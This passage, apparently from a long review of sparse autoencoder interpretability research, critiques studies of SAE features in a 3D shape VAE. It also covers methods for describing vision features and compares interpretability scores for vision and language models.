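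The equation does not establish this. It holds for any sum of directions and strengths, including one in which the strengths vary smoothly with the coordinates. With 512 directions in a 64-dimensional space, the same latent can also be written as many different sums, and the equation does not determine which one the network uses. A weaker influence on a direction also does not mean that the direction must change. If high and low points both push towards the same direction for height, the feature can stay continuous. Miao and colleagues did not track the features through the VAE's training, and they list a study of gradients in toy models as future work.

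They explain the centred transition points similarly. Near the transition, a small change in strength changes the error a lot, so they argue that training pushes the "on" and "off" strengths away from it on both sides. Averaged over many cases, the transition then falls halfway between them.

They are more cautious about the two peaks. They "speculate" that Dora-VAE shifts interference from superposition onto whichever features matter least for the current object. This would strengthen or weaken those features and move their transition points. If they are right, the network determines separately for each input how important each feature is. That would be a notable finding about superposition, but the evidence is indirect.

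To test whether the offset arises because the SAE misjudges the strength of some features, Miao and colleagues compared three predictors of a feature's transition point. The logarithm of the impact accounted for 18% to 19% of the variation, the feature's average strength for 4% to 6%, and the share of latents on which it fires for about 2%. They conclude that the offset does not come from the SAE. However, they calculated impact and transition point from the same error curve, so the two may be related for reasons other than interference. The test also covers only two of the ways an SAE might go wrong.

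The error measure could explain part of the pattern. If a small ablation changes each predicted occupancy in proportion to $t$, and the predictions started out accurate, the squared error grows as $t^2$ and reaches half its final value at $t \approx 0.71$. A late transition point can therefore occur without any interference, but this does not explain the early peak.

### How a continuous code could give the same results

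The case for discrete states rests on three observations: features fire in bands, error curves are S-shaped, and shapes appear without sliding. Each could also arise from a continuous code. Miao and colleagues did not test these continuous explanations, which are inferred from the architecture and other SAE research.

Because the SAE learned bands, Dora-VAE probably does not store position only along straight lines. If it stored each coordinate along a straight line, two features per axis could represent the coordinate exactly, with only one active at a time. That would be more accurate than a set of bands and use no more active features, and BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty to favour tiling. The VAE could still store position continuously along a curve, which an SAE can cut into pieces, as Bhalla and colleagues found in a language model.

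The positional embedding is a reason to expect a curve, because embeddings of this type usually consist of sines and cosines of the coordinates at several frequencies. Suppose a latent retains $\sin(4\pi x)$ for a point whose $x$ coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and a feature fires when this value exceeds 0.5. The feature is then active in four bands, each about 0.17 wide and spaced 0.5 apart. On a coloured object, the bands would look like stripes, although the sine wave has no steps. If the embedding treats each coordinate separately, as is common, this would also explain why the stripes follow the x, y and z axes and not diagonals. Miao and colleagues note that the stripes resemble positional encoding, but they treat the resemblance as something the network learned, not as a possible trace of the encoding already in its input.

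The decoder can account for the S-shaped curves. Suppose two latents share the weight at a location inside the object, one indicating that it is full and the other that it is empty. The formula for the weights then gives a predicted occupancy of $1/(1+e^{-(s_1 - s_2)})$, which follows an S-shaped curve as an ablation steadily reduces $s_1 - s_2$ from 4 to −4.

| Share of feature removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
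|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in match, $s_1 - s_2$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Predicted occupancy | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Share of final increase in squared error | 0% | 1% | 26% | 80% | 100% |

The latent changes at a constant rate, but the error follows an S-shaped curve, which is steeper for larger edits. If the difference runs from 8 to −8, the error rises from 25% to 96% of its final increase between the third and fourth columns. Miao and colleagues found that impact rises with a feature's average strength, so with a decoder like this, high-impact ablations would also have sharper curves. A real reconstruction averages over many locations, which would flatten the curve if the locations switched at different points. The example shows only that an S-shaped curve does not require discrete features.

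The same calculation may explain why shapes appear instead of sliding. If an image of the object shows only locations with a predicted occupancy above 0.5, a shape whose occupancy rises slowly from 0.1 to 0.6 will seem to appear suddenly as it passes 0.5. Ablation also moves a latent in a straight line, which can take it off the curve of real positions. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a similar jump when they steered a small video-prediction network along a straight line.

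The noise that a VAE adds to every latent is a better reason to expect discrete states than the gradient argument. It makes codes that lie too close together hard to tell apart. A network could avoid this by using a few well-separated codes, as digital signals do, but it could also stretch a continuous curve until neighbouring positions were far enough apart.

Two experiments would help decide between these accounts. The simpler one is to repeat the ablations with random directions of the same size. If they also give S-shaped curves, the shape comes from the decoder. The other is to move an object in small steps, encode it each time and track the latents themselves. A continuous code would change smoothly as the object moves, while a discrete one would stay nearly constant and then jump. Neither the SAE's cut-off nor the decoder could affect that result.

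### How well the SAE fits

Miao and colleagues also trained SAEs of other sizes. The table shows their results with an L0 of 8. The last column, explained below, does not come from the paper.

| Features | Relative error | Loss after decoding | Similarity between runs | Similarity expected for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.366 | 0.300 | 0.421 | 0.42 |
| 512 (main SAE) | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.297 | 0.30 |
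| 1,024 | 0.356 | 0.414 | 0.208 | 0.21 |

The relative error is the size of the SAE's mistake divided by the size of the latent. The main SAE misses about 13% of the latent's squared length if this is a ratio of lengths, or 36% if it is a ratio of squared lengths. Some error is unavoidable because each latent contains random noise that no sparse code can predict. But allowing 16 active features instead of eight cuts the relative error from about 0.36 to 0.187, so much of what the main SAE leaves out is not noise.

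The loss after decoding measures how well Dora-VAE reconstructs objects from the SAE's version of the latents. Miao and colleagues write that larger dictionaries improve their metrics, but with eight active features, the loss rises by 36% between 256 and 512 features and stays high at 1,024. The main SAE therefore preserves less of the information the decoder uses than an SAE half its size. With four active features, the loss falls as the dictionary grows. Miao and colleagues do not report the loss for unaltered latents, so it is hard to judge how much damage any of these SAEs does.

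Miao and colleagues tested whether the features recur by training ten SAEs for each setting on different subsets of the data and comparing their feature directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.297 for the main setting and fell as the dictionary grew. They attributed the fall to the many possible ways of tiling positions. If different runs do place the bands differently, the bands are unlikely to be fixed states of the VAE, which would count against the paper's main conclusion.

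However, the score may not measure whether features recur. The researchers aligned the dictionaries with a Procrustes method, which normally means rotating one whole set of vectors to fit another. If similar features weren't paired first, this rotation would give two sets of $n$ random directions in 64 dimensions an average similarity of about $0.85\sqrt{64/n}$. These values, shown in the last column of the table, match the reported scores almost exactly. The reported scores also barely change with the number of active features, as expected if they reflect chance. The description of the method is too brief to be certain, but the low similarity probably doesn't indicate whether the features are stable. Pairing the features before comparing them would show whether they are.

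The evidence that people can understand the features is also weak. Miao and colleagues labelled the features after looking at where they fire, but do not report testing whether other people or a model could predict a feature's activity from its label. They also do not compare the features with the 64 original dimensions of the latents. If those dimensions already form stripes along the axes, the SAE has only made an existing pattern sparser.

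### Other 3D models

All of these results come from one SAE design applied to one VAE. Miao and colleagues propose testing their conclusions on text and images and on two other 3D networks, PointNet++ and LION. A search found no SAE studies of other 3D shape VAEs, or of VGGT and DUSt3R, which reconstruct scenes from photographs. The search did not cover point-cloud networks, the generators TRELLIS and Hunyuan3D, or replications of the Dora-VAE study.

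TRELLIS would make a useful comparison because it stores its latents differently. Lai and colleagues explain that it attaches each latent to a small cube in a 3D grid and keeps only the cubes near the object's surface. This takes many more latents, over 20,000 for a grid with 64 cubes along each side, but the grid already records each latent's position. If an SAE trained on those latents found few position features, the bands in Dora-VAE would probably come from its unordered code and not from 3D data in general. An SAE trained on TRELLIS might also have more room in its dictionary for features representing surfaces, parts and kinds of object.

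## How are features described when no word fits them?

Naming a feature from the images that activate it most strongly works well for a flag, but less well for a texture, a composition or a subtle marking, and it can lead to the wrong name. Newer methods trace which part of an image activates the feature, steer a model with the feature and record what changes, or generate an image that activates it. These methods have corrected some descriptions or made them more precise, but none works reliably for every feature.

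### How top images mislead

Chatzoudis and colleagues found a feature whose top-activating images all show a white throat and black eyes. The images alone do not establish whether the feature responds to the throat, the eyes or the combination.

Different features can also have nearly the same top images. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two features that fire on almost identical images and regions, although one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports that features labelled "baby", "cute girl" and "playing girl" can mark similar parts of a picture.

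Highlighting the patches where a feature fires helps describe the feature only if those patches contain what it responds to. In a vision transformer they may not, because each layer mixes information from different patches. If, after one layer, 20% of the vector for a patch of floor comes from the floor and 80% from a patch showing spilled pills, a feature for pills may fire on the floor patch.

### Tracing a feature to its cause

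Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a similar case in CLIP. A feature they call "Despair" fired most strongly on a patch of background floor, but they traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature seemed to respond to open mouths, but it fired only when eyes and a nose were also present, so they call it "roaring face".

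The method starts with the feature's strength at one patch and works backwards through the SAE's encoder and CLIP's layers. At each step, it divides the strength among the inputs that contributed to it, until every patch of the original image has a share. The patches with the largest shares likely activated the feature.

To check this, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches from the original in order of importance, measuring how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered much faster when they ranked patches by their shares than by where the feature fires. Ranking by shares did slightly better even for features that fire on their own subject. This is causal evidence because they changed the input and reran CLIP, although a few patches on a blank background are unlike CLIP's usual inputs.

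They also checked the first 100 SAE features in each layer by hand for ones that activate in a different place from their cause. These were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. Those in the late layers tend to represent abstract concepts, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

The 14% is a rough figure. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. The share could also differ in the rest of the dictionary, because they used Matryoshka SAEs, whose first features tend to be the broadest.

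Tracing shows where the cause is, but not which of its properties matters. If a bird's tail makes a feature fire, the feature could still represent the tail's colour, shape or pose.

### Labels from a second model

Researchers also label vision features automatically, as they do in language models. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 131,072 features on layer 25 of the language model inside LLaVA-NeXT. To label each feature, they took the five images with the highest average activation, blacked out all but the most active patches, and prompted a larger vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision, to describe what the visible parts had in common.

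To score a label, a segmentation model marks everything in the image that fits it. The score is the overlap between the marked area and the area where the feature fires, called intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{patches in both areas}}{\text{patches in either area}}$$

For example, if the feature fires on 20 patches and the label covers 30, with 10 in common, the IoU is 10/40 = 0.25. The table shows the averages for 5,000 features. It also gives a CLIP score, which measures how well the label matches the images, and the same score for randomly chosen images.

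| Kind of feature | IoU | CLIP score | CLIP score, random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 | 18.1 |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 | 19.6 |

By the CLIP score, labels for colours and textures were only barely or modestly better than chance, while those for scenes and objects were clearly better. The low scores may partly reflect the scoring method, since a segmentation model built to find objects may do badly at finding "red" even if the label is right. In a small check, two experts each judged 60 labels and accepted 75% overall. GPT-4o accepted 89% in a larger test, so automatic judging may accept too many labels.

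Poor labels for colour and texture features matter because these features are common. Zhang and colleagues found that features for colour, shape and pattern are among the most active in most images. In one joyful picture, the feature for happiness was only the 78th most active. They consider the prominence of low-level features a key difference from language models. Language models also have low-level features, such as those for single tokens, but these can be named after the token.

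When a model accepts text as well as images, researchers can try to name a feature by finding the words that activate it most. *Sparse CLIP* does this with a list of 98,619 words. The method requires features that respond to both text and images, but most SAE features in ordinary CLIP respond mainly to one or the other. It also assigns words to every feature, even when none on the list fits.

### Asking a model what it sees

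Zhang and colleagues also tried steering LLaVA-NeXT with a feature and asking the model what it saw in a plain white image. They tested 100 object features, and only 11 changed the answer. Even when steering changes the answer, the new answer may not match what activates the feature. For example, a feature that fired on pictures of chairs made the model tell a story about a chairman.

Ferrando and colleagues instead add the feature inside the image encoder. This method takes one run per feature and no example images. It led them to the perspective and depth features in SigLIP, Gemma 3's image encoder, and they also used it on a second vision-language model, InternVL3.

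They compared these descriptions with ones based on the top five images. One version of the top-image method masked the patches where the feature was inactive, and another left the whole image visible and added a heatmap. A third method combined the top images with steering.

One test of a description was the overlap score used by Zhang and colleagues. In another, the researchers generated pictures from the description and checked whether the feature fired more on these than on random photographs, reporting the result as an AUROC.

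| Description based on | IoU, Gemma 3 middle layer | AUROC, Gemma 3 middle layer | AUROC, Gemma 3 later layer | AUROC, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top images, masked | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heatmap | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Top images, heatmap, with steering | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Descriptions made from steering alone matched those made from the top images on overlap but did worse on generated pictures. Combining the two methods gave the best AUROC in all three cases. Steering with random directions produced descriptions that still scored 0.149 on overlap, so the overlap scores are less informative than they look. On generated pictures, random directions did no better than chance, so the descriptions depend on the feature.

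Steering did help with features for backgrounds. For one feature, the description from top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. The animals were in the top images only because they often appear against that background. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features for which the two methods differed most on overlap. In Gemma, 125 features that steering described as backgrounds were described as animals from top images with heatmaps. With masks, the number fell to 23, so most of these errors probably arose because the heatmaps left the animal visible.

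The test with generated pictures is unlikely to catch such errors. If a branch feature is wrongly described as "a bird on a branch", the generated picture will include a branch, so the feature will still fire. This may be one reason heatmaps scored higher than masks.

Ferrando and colleagues also conclude that steering is particularly good at bringing out low-level features, such as repeating patterns and surface textures. They picked the best of the three descriptions for each feature, then sorted these best descriptions by how abstract they were. Many of the low-level ones came from steering, but this count doesn't separately measure how accurately steering describes textures. The method may favour textures because adding one direction at every position of a blank image is rather like covering it with a uniform pattern.

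The language model can also hallucinate. When the researchers showed the largest version of Gemma 3 the white image without steering, it described a stylised bird in flight. The two smaller versions correctly described the image as blank. The largest version still gave the best descriptions overall when steered.

### Showing the feature as a picture

Another approach is to show what activates the feature instead of describing it in words. Researchers did this for older image classifiers by starting with an image and adjusting it step by step until a chosen neuron activated strongly. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) adapted the technique to SAE features in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the SAE from SAeUron.

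One way to visualize a feature in a diffusion model is to adjust the compressed code of an image to increase the feature's activation. Because a feature may be active at only some denoising steps, this is done at up to three steps where it is most often among the strongest features. Fresh noise can also be added each time, so that the network receives the mixture of image and noise it was trained on for that step. After 100 adjustments, the VAE turns the code into a picture.

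Without further limits, the adjustments usually produce noise that activates the feature but shows nothing recognisable. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore start from an image made by steering with the same feature, smooth out fine detail as they adjust it, and penalise codes outside the VAE's normal range.

Their clearest example is feature 9984. Its top images share no object or texture, and steering produced vague grey-beige strokes. The optimised pictures consistently showed colourful strokes running from top left to bottom right, across different denoising steps and random starts. The researchers then noticed that the top images were composed along the same diagonal, so "diagonal composition" is a reasonable name for the feature.

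A test on ordinary images would make the evidence stronger. Mirroring the feature's top images would reverse the diagonal but barely change their content, so the activation should fall if the feature responds to the diagonal's direction. Szokalski and Modrzejewski did not report such a test. Their optimised pictures also reached activations of 7 to 10.6, while the maximum in normal use was 3 to 4, so the pictures may exaggerate the pattern or include details that rarely matter.

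The optimisation settings also affect the picture. Feature 14's picture first looked like a muddy crowd, then like cables when the researchers put stronger limits on the optimisation. The cables match the feature's top images, but the researchers chose the settings by looking for clearer results. They studied one layer of one model and judged every picture by eye.

Image encoders do not produce pictures, so Gu and colleagues used a separate decoder to turn an encoder's patch vectors back into an image. They strengthened or weakened one feature in the patches where it was most active, decoded both versions, and compared the results. The images that most activated one feature could be explained by pale tail feathers, a certain tail pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening that feature made the tail whiter, which supports the pale-feather explanation.

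The decoded pictures are not fully reliable. When Gu and colleagues re-encoded them, the feature had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Some pictures may show side effects of the edit, or what the decoder tends to produce, instead of the feature.

### What each method can reveal

Top images, tracing and optimisation are used to find what makes a feature fire, while steering and decoded edits are used to find its effects. Xu and colleagues drew the same distinction for image generators. One kind of method can give a clear answer where the other does not, as with feature 9984.

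| Method | What it needs | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | A large, varied image set | Where a feature usually fires | Several properties may occur together |
| Tracing to patches | A backward pass through the encoder for each image | Which parts of an image cause the activation | Does not identify the property |
| Labels from a second model | Top images and a vision-language model | Names for thousands of features | Repeats mistakes suggested by the images |
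| Steering and asking | A language model attached to the encoder | Backgrounds and textures that top images obscure | The model may invent an answer |
| Optimised images | Access to the generator's gradients, and careful tuning | Layouts and patterns with no obvious name | Results depend on the settings |
| Decoded edits | A decoder trained for the encoder | The visible change linked to a feature | The edit may not change the feature as intended |

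Dora-VAE's decoder can already turn edited latents into shapes, so edits of this kind might also help describe the 3D features that Miao and colleagues could not label.

### What is lost in words

Gu and colleagues also measured how much a written description leaves out. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images would activate the feature more. The images were similar overall but activated the feature to very different degrees. Each result below covers 1,000 features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with five pairs of images per feature. Random guessing would score 50%.

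| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence written from the top images | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Both, plus decoded edits | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The same model wrote the sentences, so the first two rows compare words with the images they came from. On ImageNet, where the categories are broad, words did almost as well as images. For birds and cars, the sentences lost between a fifth and more than a third of the images' advantage over guessing. Features that separate similar species or car models seem to depend on details that a sentence leaves out. The same loss could affect any interpretability score that relies on captions.

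Some of the gap may come from the test, because a model shown example images can pick the new image that looks more like them without working out what the feature represents. In a smaller test on 200 bird features, the gap between the sentence and the top images was only 0.5 points, although it widened when the researchers added more informative evidence.

Contrasting images, on which the feature does not fire, were more useful than decoded edits. Adding them to the top images raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points, and then adding the edits changed it by −0.7 to +1.8 points. Contrasting images also require much less computation, because they need no decoder or steering, only a record of which images leave the feature inactive.

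## Are the features as interpretable as those in language models?

The clearest vision features are as easy to recognise as the clearest ones in language models, but the evidence does not show which field's features are easier to understand on average. Scores for vision features depend heavily on the scoring method. The only direct comparison with text uses different scoring models, feature selections and kinds of SAE for vision and text. Some scores also barely change when an untrained SAE replaces a trained one.

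### Do a feature's images look alike?

The most favourable evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Pach, Karthik and colleagues. Their monosemanticity score (MS) measures how similar the images that activate a feature are. A separate encoder, DINOv2, turns every image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images $n$ and $m$. The score is an average of these similarities, weighted by how strongly the feature fires on both images:

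$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{z}_n \tilde{z}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{z}_n \tilde{z}_m}$$

Here $\tilde{z}_n$ is the feature's strength on image $n$, rescaled to range from 0 to 1 across the images. Suppose two photographs of parrots have a similarity of 0.8, and a photograph of a ruler has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. A feature scores 0.8 if it fires fully on the parrots and not at all on the ruler, and (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.33 if it fires fully on all three.

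Pach and colleagues scored CLIP's neurons and SAE features on ImageNet photographs that were not used to train the SAEs. The best neuron scored 0.01 in every layer they tested, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE. About 90% of SAE features scored higher than the neurons even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons, so sparsity helps even without a larger dictionary.

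The best feature's score is a poor guide to the scores of the rest. A feature that activates on just two nearly identical photographs can score close to 1, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain one. Pach and colleagues report average scores of 0.12 to 0.23 for SAE features on CLIP's final output, and only 0.03 to 0.06 at layer 11. For the final output, the average also depends on how many features the SAE may use.

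| Features active per image | Variance explained | Average MS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

The comparison with neurons favours SAE features because they are zero on most photographs, whether or not they match concepts better. A neuron takes both negative and positive values, so after rescaling, its value for an ordinary photograph falls somewhere in the middle of the range. Thousands of ordinary photographs then outweigh the few that activate the neuron strongly, and its score ends up near the average similarity of all ImageNet pairs. The neurons' scores were indeed almost identical, averaging 0.0135 with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004 in each layer. Setting all but each neuron's strongest values to zero before scoring would make the comparison fairer.

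Pach and colleagues also checked the score against human judgement. They showed people the 16 images that most activated each of two units (neurons or SAE features) and asked which set looked more similar and focused. Across 1,000 pairs and 71 participants, the majority answer agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. Small and large score differences count equally in the overall figure, but two features from the same SAE usually have fairly close scores, so agreement on a random pair would be lower.

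The test shows that the score matches people's judgments of which images look alike, but not that it measures whether a feature has one meaning. For example, CLIP's Brazil feature fires on a flag, a city skyline and a paving pattern. The DINOv2 similarities between these images would probably be low, so the feature could get a low score even though its meaning is clear.

### Steering LLaVA's answers

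If a feature's meaning is clear, adding it to a model should have a predictable effect. Pach and colleagues tested this in LLaVA. They trained an SAE on patch vectors from its CLIP encoder and set one feature to a chosen strength at every position. They then gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they strengthened a pencil feature, the poem began to mention attributes of pencils and eventually described only those.

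Negative strengths suppressed a concept. When the researchers weakened a knife feature, LLaVA first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still mentioned the strawberries and the cutting board.

In a larger test, the researchers steered each of 1,000 features while asking LLaVA to describe a white image in one word. They then used CLIP to compare that word with the 16 images that most activate the feature. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. This gain is about half the difference between the average similarity of ImageNet photographs to a random class name (0.185) and to the correct one (0.283). Steering ten features on 1,000 photographs gave a similar gain, from 0.211 to 0.263.

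The 1,000 features were the first in the dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE, which tends to place its broadest features at the start, so the rest may behave differently. The average also obscures failures. In a similar test by Kulkarni and colleagues, about 81% of features were below average on interpretability, steerability or both.

### An autointerpretability score for images

The monosemanticity score relies on image similarity, so it offers no direct comparison with text. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, instead adapted the autointerpretability score (AIS), in which a language model predicts a feature's strength from a written description. Their version has four steps:

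1. LLaVA captions each square of a 4 × 4 grid laid over the image, describing its textures, shapes and colours.
2. Gemma, Google's open language model, reads the captions for five images that strongly activate the feature, along with the feature's strength on each square, and writes a description.
3. Gemma reads the captions for ten more images, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random, and uses the description to predict the feature's strength on all 160 squares.
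4. The AIS is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

The researchers trained three types of SAE on patch vectors from three encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. They used three image sets: birds, 100 ImageNet classes, and everyday objects from Caltech101. Each SAE had 12,288 features, and the researchers scored up to 200 of the most active. The table gives the range across the nine combinations of encoder and image set, with averages calculated from the paper's figures.

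| SAE | Features active per patch | Variance explained | Mean AIS, lowest to highest | Average of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,150 | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 | 0.35 |

The matching-pursuit SAE, which picks features one at a time, did best on average. But this is a poor test of the ReLU and TopK SAEs, because neither was usefully sparse. Each activation vector contains only 384 or 768 numbers, and both SAEs used at least three times that many active features to reconstruct it. In the ReLU SAEs, half of all features were active, probably because the encoder centred each feature's values around zero before ReLU removed the negative half, and the sparsity penalty was too weak to remove more. A TopK SAE with the more usual $k$ of 32 or 64 might score quite differently.

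The ReLU SAEs may not have learned their feature directions. Chiaburu and colleagues report the highest similarity between any two directions in each dictionary. For the ReLU SAEs, it was 0.3146 on all three image sets with DINOv2, and 0.2111 on all three with each of the other encoders. Dictionaries learned from different images should not have the same highest similarity to four decimal places. With this many random directions, the highest similarity would be about 0.29 in 384 dimensions and 0.21 in 768, close to the reported values. The directions may therefore have stayed at their random starting points while the SAE's encoder alone learned to reconstruct the activations. Chiaburu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

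The ReLU SAE was compared with DINOv2's own dimensions on the bird images. Many of those dimensions had no positive activity on the test images and received no score, so the averages for early layers come from very few of the 200 selected dimensions.

| DINOv2 layer | AIS, SAE features | AIS, original dimensions | Original dimensions scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.299 | 0.297 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.397 | 0.277 | 33 |
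| 8 | 0.297 | 0.238 | 73 |
| Final | 0.349 | 0.276 | 198 |

Only the final layer's row has nearly complete data, and the SAE's advantage there is 0.07. In Pythia, by contrast, SAE features scored well above neurons in early layers but lost most of that advantage in late ones.

### What the image AIS leaves out

Two checks support the method. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the AIS fell to about zero, so the score depends on how the captions describe each square. They also surveyed people, who described two features, one for branches and one for water, and predicted the strengths themselves. Across 14 images, people's scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.62.

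The survey used so few images that the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The researchers also excluded 5 of the 21 participants because their descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, which makes the features seem easier to understand than they were for the whole group. Both features, branches and water, are easy to name, so the survey does not test how the method handles subtler ones.

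An incomplete description can also get a high AIS. Gemma's description of one feature as responding to green vegetation scored 0.76. But in the examples given to Gemma, the feature fired as strongly on a patch of blue sky as on a leaf, and less strongly on feathers. It may respond to background in general. The background in bird photographs is often vegetation, so the narrower description still predicts the feature's activation well.

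A low AIS is equally ambiguous, because Gemma is given captions instead of images. If a caption omits the relevant detail, even a clear feature becomes unpredictable. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captioning errors lower the score, and they found that most of the words in Gemma's descriptions were generic.

They also compared the AIS with six other measures, including variance explained, sparsity, and the overlap between feature directions. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and none of those pairs included the AIS or the monosemanticity score. In one of the three, sparser SAEs had more overlap, contrary to the usual theory that a good SAE is sparse and has nearly perpendicular directions. However, these correlations mostly reflect differences between three SAE designs, because sparsity hardly varied within each design.

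The lack of agreement with the monosemanticity score can be explained more simply by how Chiaburu and colleagues calculated it. They divided by the number of image pairs, as an earlier version of the monosemanticity paper did, instead of by the total weight. With that formula, a feature that fires fully on 1% of images gets weight from only about 0.01% of the pairs, so its score is near zero however similar those images are. In all nine combinations, SAEs with more active features scored higher, with the ReLU SAE highest and the matching-pursuit SAE lowest. With Pach and colleagues' corrected formula, sparser codes score higher instead. Chiaburu and colleagues' very low scores, from 0.0004 to 0.106, are therefore not evidence that patch features are less monosemantic than image-level ones.

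### Comparing the scores with text

Chiaburu and colleagues report an AIS of about 0.35 for a ReLU SAE trained on DINOv2 activations from bird images. They compare this with a score of about 0.15 for text, which they take from Cunningham and colleagues, and say that vision SAEs "compare favorably". The difference does not show that vision features are clearer.

The choice of scoring model alone can account for a gap of this size. On the same SAE, the image AIS ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 depending on which version of Gemma wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, and the text study used different models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The task also differed, because the model predicts a feature's strength on single tokens for text but its average strength over a sixteenth of the picture for images. It makes each image prediction from a caption of several sentences, and neighbouring squares often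 look alike.

The choice of features also favors the image score. Chiaburu and colleagues scored the 100 features with the highest average activity, which are likely to represent common things such as vegetation. The text score covers 150 features from the final layer of a small Pythia model, and an earlier layer would probably have scored higher. The image SAE also had half of its features active, making its code much less sparse than the one used for text.

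Scores for the image SAEs alone ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, a spread more than twice the gap between images and text. Chiaburu and colleagues also list scores of around 0.65 for protein models, but few people would find protein features easier to understand than pictures of branches.

A fair comparison would apply the same SAE designs and scoring method to both kinds of model. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) mostly does this. It scores monosemanticity for five types of SAE, trained on several language models and two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a version of FLUX.2. However, it scores only ten features per SAE, while an SAE's dictionary usually contains thousands. This gives 360 features from language models and 90 from image generators for each type of SAE.

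### Matching features to human annotations

Captions and similarity scores are indirect measures of interpretability. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) instead used bird photographs that people had already labelled with attributes such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes from COCO that people had labelled with the objects they contain. They trained four types of SAE on image-level vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, with 128 to 4,096 features, and looked for the features that best matched each label.

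A concept may be spread over several features, so the method can combine up to three and treat the concept as present if any of them fires. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. A feature that fires on 50 of them and on nothing else has an F1 score of 0.67. If a second feature fires only on 30 of the rest, the two together score 0.89. Combined features consistently matched the labels better than single features did.

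Every SAE still performed much worse than a linear probe, a classifier trained on the encoder's vectors with the same labels. The encoders therefore contain information about these attributes that the SAE features do not isolate. Smith and colleagues found a similar result in a language model, where a linear probe beat SAE features at detecting harmful requests.

A match could still reflect something that merely occurs alongside the attribute, such as a habitat. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In the bird pairs, a plain breast might become spotted while the bird's pose and the background stay the same. In the COCO pairs, one type of object disappears. They then calculated

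$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the features for the added attribute fire, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" features switch on in 30% of pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 20%, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. For COCO, where the edits only remove objects, the first term is zero.

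The two tests gave different results for large dictionaries. On the birds, larger TopK SAEs matched the labels better up to 2,048 features, but their response to edited pictures peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On COCO, label matching improved with size for all four designs, but the response to edits declined in the largest dictionaries for three of them. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. But their largest dictionary is a twelfth the size of those in the Prisma SAEs, and the bird images are few and narrow in subject, so the best size could be larger for an SAE trained on more varied data.

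This is the strongest of the three vision measures because it changes one visible property and checks a prediction. But it tests features only against labelled concepts, so it would give no credit to a feature that consistently responded to an unlabelled one, such as diagonal composition. Klotz and colleagues also did not test language models, so their scores can't show whether vision features are more or less interpretable than language features.

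### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

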